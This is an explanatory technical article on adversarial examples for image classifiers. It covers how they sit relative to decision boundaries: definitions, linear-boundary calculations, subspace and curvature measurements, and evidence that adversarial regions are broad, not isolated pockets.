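# Adversarial examples and where they lie relative to a classifier's decision boundaries

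## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and the meanings of "concentrated"

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Usually it is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these inputs and produced them for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On one small network for handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than four times as strong caused errors on only 4.3 percent of the images.

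Errors are evidently nearby, yet random sampling almost never finds one. Researchers have mostly tried to explain this gap in geometric terms, such as pockets, subspaces and boundaries. They also often use the word "concentrated", which covers at least five different claims. Distinguishing these claims requires a few definitions.

### Images as points

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is described by 3,072 numbers. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If each number is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every possible image lies in a cube with sides of length 1.

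At each point, a classifier computes one score per class (the raw scores are called logits) and outputs the class with the highest score. This divides the cube into decision regions, each containing all the inputs with the same label. The decision boundary is the surface between these regions, where the two highest scores are equal. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points x where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), and fᵢ is the score for class i. With more than two classes, there must also be no higher third score, since otherwise the label at x is neither i nor j.

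Pictures of a decision boundary can mislead because each shows only a flat, two-dimensional slice, while the boundary in a 3,072-dimensional space has 3,071 dimensions. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) show slices through the neighbourhood of an image in which the boundary looks sharply bent, flat or very far away, depending on which two directions span the slice. They also caution that nearly all of these geometric findings come from work on images. Whether they carry over to text or tabular data probably depends on whether distance is meaningful there.

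The distance between two inputs depends on the norm used to measure it. For a change r, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |rᵢ|. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.22. Putting the whole 0.22 into one value of one pixel leaves the ℓ2 norm the same but makes the ℓ∞ norm 55 times as large. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used that storage limit to motivate the ℓ∞ norm, arguing that there is no good reason for the label to change when every value has moved by less than the precision of the sensor or the file.

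The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks within that budget. Finding the worst possible change is intractable for a deep network, so experimenters run approximate attacks, and the robust accuracy they measure is an upper bound on the true value. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, made one type of network misclassify 89.4 percent of test digits, compared with about 1 percent without the attack. The network's robust accuracy at that budget was therefore at most 10.6 percent.

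Robust accuracy depends on boundary distance, because an input withstands every attack within ε exactly when the classifier labels it correctly and the boundary is more than ε away. A plot of true robust accuracy against ε therefore shows the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and have the boundary beyond each distance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also describe a second measure, the average boundary distance over the data. It requires no choice of ε, but the average can be large even when many inputs are very close to the boundary.

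### Three definitions of an adversarial example

"Mislabels" hides a choice. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one, h the classifier, and c the function that gives the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what h(x′) has to differ from:

- **Changed prediction:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The label flips, whether or not it was right to begin with.
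- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The altered input belongs to the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The new label differs from the true label of the original.

All three definitions cover the same inputs if the classifier labels the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label, so that h(x) = c(x) = c(x′). Both conditions almost always hold for an accurate image classifier and an invisible change. For this reason, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) treat the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

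In theory, the three definitions of an adversarial example can give very different results. For example, a classifier that is never wrong has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because it has no errors for an attacker to reach. Under either of the other two definitions, it has one wherever a small change turns a real 3 into a real 8.

Diochnos and colleagues work through a less contrived case, the monotone conjunction, a rule that outputs "yes" when every bit on some list equals 1. Suppose the learned rule lists 20 bits and the true rule lists only 4 of those 20. By their formula, changing the prediction on a random input takes about 10 flipped bits on average, half the length of the learned rule, but reaching an input that the learned rule mislabels takes at most 5. The attacker sets the 4 relevant bits to 1, which makes the right answer "yes", and makes sure at least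 one of the other 16 is 0, so that the learned rule still outputs "no". The changed-prediction definition does not count this as an adversarial example, because the prediction stayed the same while the right answer changed.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default for this reason. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that in practice one usually cannot measure the error region, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. Measurements of the boundary rely on the changed prediction, which needs no ground truth, while some of the best-known theorems concern the error region.

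### The distance to a flat boundary

For a linear classifier one can work out the boundary distance by hand. Suppose there are two classes and a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value, b is a constant, and the sign of f(x) decides the label. The boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0. A change r reaches it when w·(x + r) + b = 0, which means w·r = −f(x). Now w·r can never exceed ‖w‖‖r‖ in size (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so r must have length at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. It attains that minimum when it lies along w. So, in the ℓ2 norm:

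distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, reached by r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

For a two-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.7) and a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −4, the score is 1.8 + 2.8 − 4 = 0.6. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the boundary is 0.6/5 = 0.12 away in the ℓ2 norm. The shortest change that reaches it is (−0.072, −0.096), which moves x to (0.528, 0.604), where the score is 0. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.6/7, or about 0.086 per pixel.

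Two pixels are too few to show the effect of high dimension. Suppose instead that a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, one for each value in a CIFAR-10-sized input, that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the input's score is 0.5. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is then 0.9. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.016, about four of the smallest steps that an 8-bit file can store, because thousands of tiny changes all push the score the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this kind of calculation. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity with the weight vector w of only about 1/√3072 in magnitude, so the boundary is some 55 times farther away along it, at about 50, in a cube whose longest diagonal is 55. A flat boundary, with no pockets or curvature, is therefore enough to explain why random noise is harmless even when small chosen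 changes are dangerous.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that repeated use of the linear formula works well on deep networks, even though they are not linear. Their algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class, |fₖ − f_c| / ‖wₖ − w_c‖, where c is now the current class, k is a rival, and the w's are the gradients of their scores. It moves to the nearest of these boundaries and repeats until the label changes. (The nearest rival need not be the class with the second-highest score, since the gradients differ too.) The length of the total change is an upper bound on the true boundary distance, because an input with another label exists that close and a closer one may exist. At the true nearest point, the change would meet the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool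 does not guarantee this, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) adds a projection step that steers the change towards it.

### Five claims under one word

One claim is that adversarial inputs take up very little volume. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they form low-probability "pockets", which are rarely or never met in a test set but lie near almost every test case, just as there are rational numbers near every real number. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned this comparison into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test. Its errors have zero volume, yet some lie arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin fairly object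 that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

It also matters which volume is measured. The region on the wrong side of a flat boundary can fill half the cube yet take up a negligible share of the space around the image. In the example with 3,072 weights, the boundary is only 0.9 from the image, but a random change of length 5 would practically never cross it, because the change's component toward the boundary would have to be about ten standard deviations above its mean.

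Another claim is about how many directions lead to adversarial examples. An adversarial subspace is a set of mutually orthogonal directions in which the boundary is close to a given input. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found about 44 such directions on average for a digit network with 784 input dimensions, using changes of ℓ2 length up to 5. That is under 6 percent of the available dimensions, but far more than there would be if the adversarial examples lay in an isolated pocket. The number of directions doesn't determine how much volume adversarial examples occupy, since a flat 44-dimensional sheet has zero volume in 784 dimensions.

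A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, divides input space into many linear regions and computes a fixed linear function plus a constant on each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that these regions are denser along the line from a test image towards an adversarial one than along a random line. Where the regions are dense, the network's scores change slope often, but they can do so without the label changing, so a high density of linear regions doesn't prove that a decision boundary is near.

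"Concentration of measure", by contrast, is a term from probability theory for the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any given set of non-negligible probability. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) applies this to classifiers. If the data come from such a space, then for any classifier with a non-negligible error rate, most inputs lie near an error, regardless of how the classifier was trained. The premise concerns the distribution of the data, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues present evidence that photographs do not meet it.

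The remaining claim is that adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary, and one version of it is true by construction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label. A search for that change ends at the boundary, where the label changes. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepFool as stopping as soon as the label differs. In practice, it often converges onto the boundary, so its designers multiply the final change by 1.02 to cross it. The results lie at the boundary because of how the algorithm works, so we can't learn anything about the network from their position there.

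Attacks with a fixed budget can move an image farther than needed to cross the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, for example, always takes one step of size ε. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a one-step attack of ℓ2 length 5 on a digit network, the boundary was on average only 1.64 away in the direction of the step, so the typical altered image landed well beyond it. A weak version of the claim still holds, because the straight line from a correctly labelled image to its misclassified copy must cross the boundary somewhere, and the copy cannot be farther than ε from that crossing.

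None of this explains why ε can be so small. On GoogLeNet, a network for full-sized photographs, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19 percent of the length of the image vector, and the definitions don't require the boundary to be that close to ordinary pictures. The substantive questions are why it is so close, in how many independent directions it stays that close, and how large the region of wrong labels on the far side is. Distance to the boundary alone can't answer them, because a thin spike of wrong labels and a broad region of them can be equally far from an image.

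## Isolated points or broad regions

Adversarial inputs across a nearby decision boundary might be isolated points, each surrounded by correctly labelled inputs, or the nearest one might lie at the edge of a region that stretches across much of input space. In 2013, Szegedy, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed something like isolated points. A year later, Goodfellow, Szegedy and a colleague argued for broad regions.

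An isolated adversarial point is of little use to an attacker if saving the file or photographing a print moves the image off it. An image inside a broad adversarial region can change slightly and still fool the classifier. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, wrote that isolated adversarial images would be much less worrying than large, compact regions of them.

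### How small a pocket can be

Szegedy and colleagues proposed the pockets, and the comparison with the rational numbers, only as a possible explanation. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, they thought the high non-linearity of deep networks made such pockets possible but gave no detailed mechanism.

A neural network's errors can't be distributed exactly like the rational numbers on the number line. The network's scores are continuous functions of the pixel values, so if a wrong class outscores the right one at some point, it also does so throughout a small enough full-dimensional ball around that point. By the same reasoning, every image that the network labels correctly has a neighbourhood free of errors. The rational numbers have neither property, because every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers.

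However, continuity doesn't determine how large these neighbourhoods are. If the ball around an adversarial input were a millionth as wide as the input's distance from the original image, the input would in practice be an isolated point. So the disagreement is about how wide the regions of wrong labels are relative to their distance from the original image.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues put the linear argument in a general form. Let n be the number of input values of a linear classifier and m its average absolute weight. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

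ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn

If the signs were random, most of the terms would cancel, and the score would typically shift by only about εm√n (for weights of similar size). With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per value, the chosen signs shift the score by 0.12 and random signs by about 0.002. The gap widens with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the shift from the chosen signs grows 49-fold and the shift from random signs only 7-fold.

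Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks behave much like linear models, because designers choose components such as ReLU units for their near-linear behaviour, which makes training easier. On this view, a change to the input is adversarial if it has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and is large enough, and the exact point it reaches hardly matters. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy broad subspaces, and explicitly rejected the idea that they lie in many fine pockets throughout the space.

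"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a logistic regression distinguishing 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent on ordinary digits and 99 percent after a one-step attack with ε = 0.25. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so non-linearity can't explain these errors. The paper also plots a deep network's scores along a single line through a picture of a 4, in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Because the plot covers only one line for one image, it doesn't show how far the region of errors extends in other directions.

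A stronger argument against isolated points comes from transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. If each network had its own arbitrary pockets of error, there would be no reason for two networks to err at the same points, let alone give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a shallow linear classifier examples that had fooled a deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. For an RBF network, whose units respond only near a stored point, the agreement was 54.3 percent. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11 percent. Averaging twelve networks didn't remove the errors either. The ensemble misclassified 91.1 percent of examples designed against all twelve and 87.9 percent of those designed against one member.

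The linear argument shows that high dimension allows small adversarial changes, but not that it guarantees them. The ℓ∞ distance to a flat boundary is |f(x)|/(mn), and a large n makes this small only if the score f(x) grows more slowly than n. Suppose a linear classifier separates uniformly dark images, with every value at 0.25, from uniformly light ones, with every value at 0.75, by comparing the average value with 0.5. Changing a label takes a shift of 0.25 in every value, whether the image has ten pixels or ten million.

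*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) presents controlled experiments that support the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but notes that linear classifiers do not always suffer from them. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports the same objection and describes a modified hypothesis, in which networks behave linearly in some parts of input space but not in others.

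*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* claims to have falsified the linearity assumption behind the explanation, because an image and its adversarial copy lie in different linear regions with many more in between. This rules out a network that is exactly linear along the whole path between the two images. But the argument for broad regions only requires the output to rise steadily in one direction, and a function made of many short linear pieces can do that.

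### Why random noise misses half of the space

Random changes to an input rarely push it across a flat decision boundary, and the rate is easy to calculate. The original argument that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets relied on random changes rarely causing errors, which a flat boundary could also explain.

Suppose the boundary is at distance r from an image, every input beyond it has the wrong label, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of the image's d values. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is Gaussian with standard deviation s, regardless of d. The chance of crossing is therefore Φ(−r/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. But the noise combines d independent parts, so its total length is about s√d.

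For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. If the noise is ten times as long as r, the shortest adversarial change, r/s is 5.5 and the noise moves the image across the boundary about once in 70 million tries, even though the region of wrong labels is half the space. Noise 20 times as long as r does so in about 0.3 percent of tries. The rate reaches 16 percent only when the noise is 55 times as long as r.

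The same calculation explains why training on random noise failed as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise of ±ε in every pixel, hoping to make it ignore such changes. It still misclassified 86.2 percent of fast-gradient examples, compared with 89.4 percent for the network trained without noise. The random noise had rarely moved training images into the region where adversarial examples lie.

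### Searching inside a random subspace

Random sampling can't distinguish tiny isolated adversarial regions from a half-space, but a search can. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, picked a random subspace of dimension m through an image and looked for the smallest perturbation within it that changed the label. They call this semi-random noise because the subspace is random but the perturbation within it is chosen adversarially. When m = 1, the search is limited to a single random line, and when m equals the input dimension d, it is unrestricted.

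For a flat boundary the distance within the subspace is |f(x)| divided by the length of the part of w that lies in the subspace. A random subspace of dimension m captures about a fraction m/d of w's squared length. The distance is therefore about

r√(d/m)

With m = 1, the formula gives r√d, or about 55r for a CIFAR-10 image. With m equal to one percent of d, it gives 10r. An attacker limited to 31 random directions out of 3,072 therefore needs a change ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the formula also holds approximately, with high probability, for curved boundaries between pairs of classes if the curvature is small enough relative to the boundary distance.

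Researchers tested the predicted distance to the decision boundary on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. In subspaces with one percent of the full dimension, the measured distance averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction. They also built a subspace from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and found a combination that was invisible in the image but made a network output "pineapple".

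This is hard to reconcile with pockets. If a single pocket lay at distance D from the image, a random 31-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space would pass no closer to the pocket's centre than about 0.995D, so it would miss the pocket unless the pocket were nearly as wide as its distance from the image. If pockets were so numerous that every subspace hit a few of them, it would be a strange coincidence for the distances to follow √(d/m) so closely. I take the agreement as good evidence that the far side of the boundary is broad, at least out to ten times the minimum distance.

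Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that networks resist random noise much as linear classifiers do, which suggests that the networks' decision boundaries are simple near the data.

An attacker who can change fewer pixel values must go farther to reach the decision boundary, and how much farther depends on the norm. If the attacker can change only a random tenth of them, a flat boundary is √10 (about 3.2) times as far away in the ℓ2 norm but ten times as far in the ℓ∞ norm, because the sum of absolute weights shrinks to a tenth. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports experiments in both norms, using subspaces spanned by random pixels and by random orthogonal vectors. It treats high dimension and local linearity as compatible explanations.

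### Early measurements around adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle started from adversarial images and examined the region around them. They produced 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a logistic regression and a convolutional network for digits, and OverFeat, a network for full-sized photographs. They then added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and to its original, drawing 100 noisy copies at each noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial distortion.

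They needed noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had produced the wrong label to remove that label completely. They concluded that adversarial images are not isolated, although the regions around the original images were much more stable. On OverFeat, in most cases either every noisy copy kept its label or every copy lost it.

These results rule out isolated points but give little information about how deep the regions are. OverFeat's input has 146,523 values, so random noise of the same length as the adversarial distortion moves an image towards or away from a flat boundary with a standard deviation of only about 1/383 of that length. Even an adversarial image that lies past the boundary by only one percent of the distortion's length is almost four standard deviations deep, so practically every noisy copy will keep the wrong label.

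Tabacof and Valle could make the wrong label disappear by adding strong enough noise to copies of an adversarial image. If the image lay beyond a single flat boundary, at least half of the copies would keep the wrong label at any noise level. But the region for one of OverFeat's 1,000 labels borders those of many other classes, so strong noise can push an image out of it in many directions.

Sampling can also miss small gaps, which a proof can exclude. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a region around an altered picture of a 5 in which a digit network provably labels every image as a 3. The region contains 10²⁸⁴ images. That number sounds overwhelming, but spread over 784 pixels it amounts to an average of only about 2.3 permitted values per pixel. If each pixel can take 256 values, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, so the region is a tiny share of the whole. It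 is continuous and has the full number of dimensions, but it is also narrow. (The true region of wrong labels may be much larger than the part that the method can certify.)

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance to the boundary in many directions. They used 1,000 random orthogonal directions for CIFAR-10 and all 784 dimensions for digits, searching both forwards and backwards along each. Around adversarial examples with minimal distortion, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. Around ordinary images, the boundary was farther away and the neighbouring classes were usually more varied.

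Small pockets could produce this result, but so could a large region. From a point on the surface of a ball of radius R in 3,072 dimensions, half of all directions lead straight out. The other half lead in, but a random direction is almost parallel to the surface, so a line along it typically leaves the ball after about 0.04R.

One of their attacks tests width better. He and colleagues designed OptMargin to defeat a defence based on majority votes over nearby inputs. It searches for a nearby input that is mislabelled and stays mislabelled when displaced in any of 19 random orthogonal directions. For CIFAR-10, each displacement had a root-mean-square size of 8 brightness steps out of 255. On a normally trained network, ordinary minimal attacks moved images by 0.82 steps on average. OptMargin moved them by 1.13, so only 0.31 more steps were needed to find inputs that tolerated displacements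 of 8 steps.

A flat boundary would give nearly that figure. A random displacement of 8 steps shifts the image perpendicular to the boundary by about 8/55, or 0.14 steps, and the worst of 19 such displacements shifts it by about 0.27. The measured extra distance on the adversarially trained network was 0.25. On the digit networks, the same calculation gives 0.02 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), but the extra distance was about 0.08. This rough comparison of averages suggests that regions of wrong labels are close to half-spaces on CIFAR-10 and narrower on digits.

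### Counting directions

A single flat boundary could account for the 44 or so orthogonal adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues found on average around digits. If the perpendicular from a digit to the boundary has length r and equal components along k orthogonal directions, each direction reaches the boundary at a distance of r√k. All 44 would reach it within the allowed ℓ2 length of 5 if r were at most 0.75.

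They also compared networks. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, summarises their finding that adversarial subspaces with more orthogonal directions transfer better to other models. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) likewise attributes transfer to different architectures sharing a large part of these subspaces. We would expect such overlap if the regions are broad, since two broad regions can differ in detail and still mostly coincide.

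Paiton and colleagues object to how the directions were counted. Tramèr and colleagues constructed orthogonal vectors but then clipped the altered images to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, which changed the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 digit images, no pair of clipped vectors was exactly orthogonal. They found the same problem in He and colleagues' digit measurements. The objection is correct, but it doesn't show how far off the count of 44 is, because vectors that are not quite orthogonal can still point in 44 independent directions.

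### Fifty directions around CIFAR-10 images

In Paiton and colleagues' own method, an optimiser looks for a short change to each image that causes a misclassification and keeps every pixel value valid. It then looks for a second change orthogonal to the first, a third orthogonal to both, and so on. The search is greedy, taking the shortest change it can find at each stage and never revisiting earlier choices. Since the optimiser may miss shorter changes, the lengths are upper bounds on the true distances.

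They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and tested a naturally trained and an adversarially trained version of each. Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss as much as the budget allows. The search found 50 orthogonal directions for every image, and they stopped it there because of the computation required.

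The table gives accuracy, in percent, when an attacker may move each image up to the stated ℓ2 length along only its first direction or only its tenth. On unchanged images, the naturally trained network scored 95.3 percent and the adversarially trained one 90.8 percent.

| ℓ2 length | Natural training, 1st direction | Natural training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
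|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

A perturbation of length 0.5 has a root-mean-square size of about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. Within that length, any one of the first ten directions was enough to fool the naturally trained network on every image. After adversarial training, the boundary was several times farther away, and the first direction stood out more from the rest. Architecture mattered much less than adversarial training. Distances were similar for the two naturally trained networks and somewhat larger for the adversarially trained WideResNet than for the adversarially trained ResNet.

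Flat boundaries alone cannot explain this result. With a flat boundary between two classes, an exact greedy search would find only one direction, the perpendicular, because every remaining direction runs parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around each image, so the search would find at most nine directions. An inexact search might miss part of a perpendicular and find extra crossings along the leftover part, but only at greater distances. The fifty short directions therefore suggest that the boundary bends in a way that keeps it near the image.

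The fifty crossings could still belong to separate, narrow regions. To check, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and searched for the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but less than proportionally as they added dimensions, and most of the growth came in the first few. In some less frequent cases, the boundary was much farther away between two of the found directions than along either one. Overall, they concluded that the boundary remains only marginally farther away than at its closest point throughout a large subspace, which contradicts the hypothesis that adversarial examples are isolated.

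### How large is a large subspace?

Fifty directions are 1.6 percent of the 3,072 available. The search stopped at fifty, so the true count could be much higher, but these data do not establish that the boundary is close in most directions. The random-noise results show that the boundary is far away along a typical direction.

The sampling between directions is also less conclusive than it appears, because Paiton and colleagues kept a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. In some subspaces, this left as few as 40 percent of the sampled directions for the naturally trained network and as few as 60 percent for the adversarially trained one. In the discarded directions, the boundary lies outside the cube of valid images, so they probably include many of the longest distances. An attacker who must produce a valid image can ignore these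 directions, but leaving them out of a description of the boundary's shape biases the distances towards small values.

Slow growth by itself is also weak evidence, because a flat boundary can produce it. In a subspace of dimension m that contains the perpendicular to such a boundary, the typical distance in a random direction grows as r√m, which is slower than proportional and steepest in the first few dimensions. The short lengths of the individual directions are better evidence. The limits of the greedy search strengthen that evidence, because a better search could find shorter changes but not longer ones.

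The effect was weaker on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For more than 95 percent of 500 test images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. At an ℓ2 length of 2, the first direction cut the naturally trained network's accuracy to 1.8 percent, but the fourth left it at 71.6 percent and the tenth at 93.6 percent. Most digit pixels are already almost fully black or white, so they can change much in only one direction. Paiton and colleagues observed that most of the adversarial digits lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the cube of allowed pixel values. In six-dimensional subspaces around digits, 90 percent of sampled directions reached the boundary only outside the cube. The finding of a "large subspace" close to the boundary therefore applies more to CIFAR-10 networks than to classifiers in general.

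### Which classes lie across the boundary, and how it curves

The 50 directions around an image don't all lead to the same wrong label. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety with entropy, which is higher when the directions are spread more evenly over the classes. For ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. It rose from 1.41 to 1.98 around pictures of deer, for example, but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 around ships. Paiton and colleagues interpret the general increase as a sign that an image's neighbouring classes depend less on semantic similarity after adversarial training.

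The pattern is weaker in WideResNet, where entropy rose for only six classes. For cats, entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in one architecture and fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the other. The figures for individual classes are probably too noisy to interpret, since they come from ten images per class and one training run per CIFAR-10 network.

Paiton and colleagues also measured principal curvatures, which describe how strongly a surface bends at a point in each of its orthogonal main directions. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces with creases, so they used networks with a smooth alternative called ELU. They count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. They used 50 images, with ten adversarial directions for each. To check their formula, they applied it to spheres, where every principal curvature equals one divided by the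 radius. It was correct to within rounding error, but two formulas from earlier curvature studies were not, though they say those formulas may have worked in their original settings.

They found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images, and more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. In naturally trained networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, which means the region of wrong labels bulges towards the image. This fits He and colleagues' finding that small steps from a minimal adversarial example mostly lead back to the original class.

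Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument concerns how quickly many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the scores, and a boundary can be flat whether the scores change quickly or slowly across it. A flat boundary explains why a region of wrong labels is broad, but the distance to that boundary depends on the size of the scores relative to their gradients.

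## How the boundary bends near data

One CIFAR-10 image has fifty short, mutually orthogonal adversarial directions around it. A set of flat boundaries can't produce that many, so the boundary must bend. How it bends affects how many directions work besides the shortest one, and whether one change can fool a network on many images at once, but it doesn't affect the length of the shortest adversarial change.

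### Defining curvature

Take an image x and one rival class. Let F be the rival's score minus the score of the image's own class. F is negative at x, zero on the boundary between the two classes and positive beyond it. At a boundary point z the gradient ∇F(z) is perpendicular to the boundary. Pick a direction v that runs along the surface, and slice the surface with the plane that contains both v and ∇F(z). The slice is a curve, and its curvature at z is

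κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The largest value of κ over all v is the first principal curvature. The largest value among directions orthogonal to that v is the second, and so on, up to d − 1 of them in a space of d dimensions.

As a check, suppose the boundary is a circle of radius R with the image inside it, and let F be the squared distance from the centre minus R². Then H is twice the identity matrix, the gradient has length 2R, and κ = 1/R. So curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the input, which matches the convention Paiton and colleagues use. Swapping the two classes in F reverses the sign of the curvature everywhere.

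For a ReLU network, H is zero almost everywhere because the scores are piecewise linear in the input. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that smooth functions approximate such networks well at a scale somewhat larger than the linear pieces. Curvature measurements on ReLU networks only make sense at that scale.

### Same distance, different number of directions

The table compares three possible boundaries for a two-dimensional image at the origin. In each case, the nearest boundary point is one unit to the right of the image, and the attacker can move the image up to two units.

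| Boundary | Curvature | Angle of directions that reach it within 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Straight vertical line | 0 | 120° out of 360° |
| Circle of radius 2 around the image, centred one unit to its left | +1/2 | 209° |
| Circle of radius 2 with wrong labels inside, centred three units to the right | −1/2 | 83° |

An attacker who knows the network needs to move the input one unit to cross the boundary in all three cases, so robust accuracy is the same. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues make the general point that curved boundaries are not necessarily easier to attack than flat ones, since the difficulty depends on the distance to the boundary. In other directions, that distance differs between the cases. Moving straight up never reaches the line, but it reaches the first circle after √3 (about 1.73) units.

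### Are decision regions in one piece?

Curvature describes the boundary close to one point. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also studied whole decision regions, to find out whether the inputs with one label form a single connected piece. Their algorithm looks for a path within the region between two inputs with the same label. It tries a straight line first. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm takes the midpoint, moves it back by the smallest possible change if it lies outside the region, and repeats the procedure on both halves. It stops when every point it samples along the path has the right label.

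They ran the algorithm on CaffeNet, an early network for the ImageNet collection of photographs, with 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three settings. Each pair contained an ordinary photograph and, depending on the setting, a second photograph with the same label, an adversarial image that the network gave that label, or random noise altered to get that label. The algorithm found a path every time, and the paths were nearly straight. An image that the network mistakes for a puma can therefore lie in the same connected region as photographs of real pumas, which is further evidence that adversarial images don't lie in isolated pockets.

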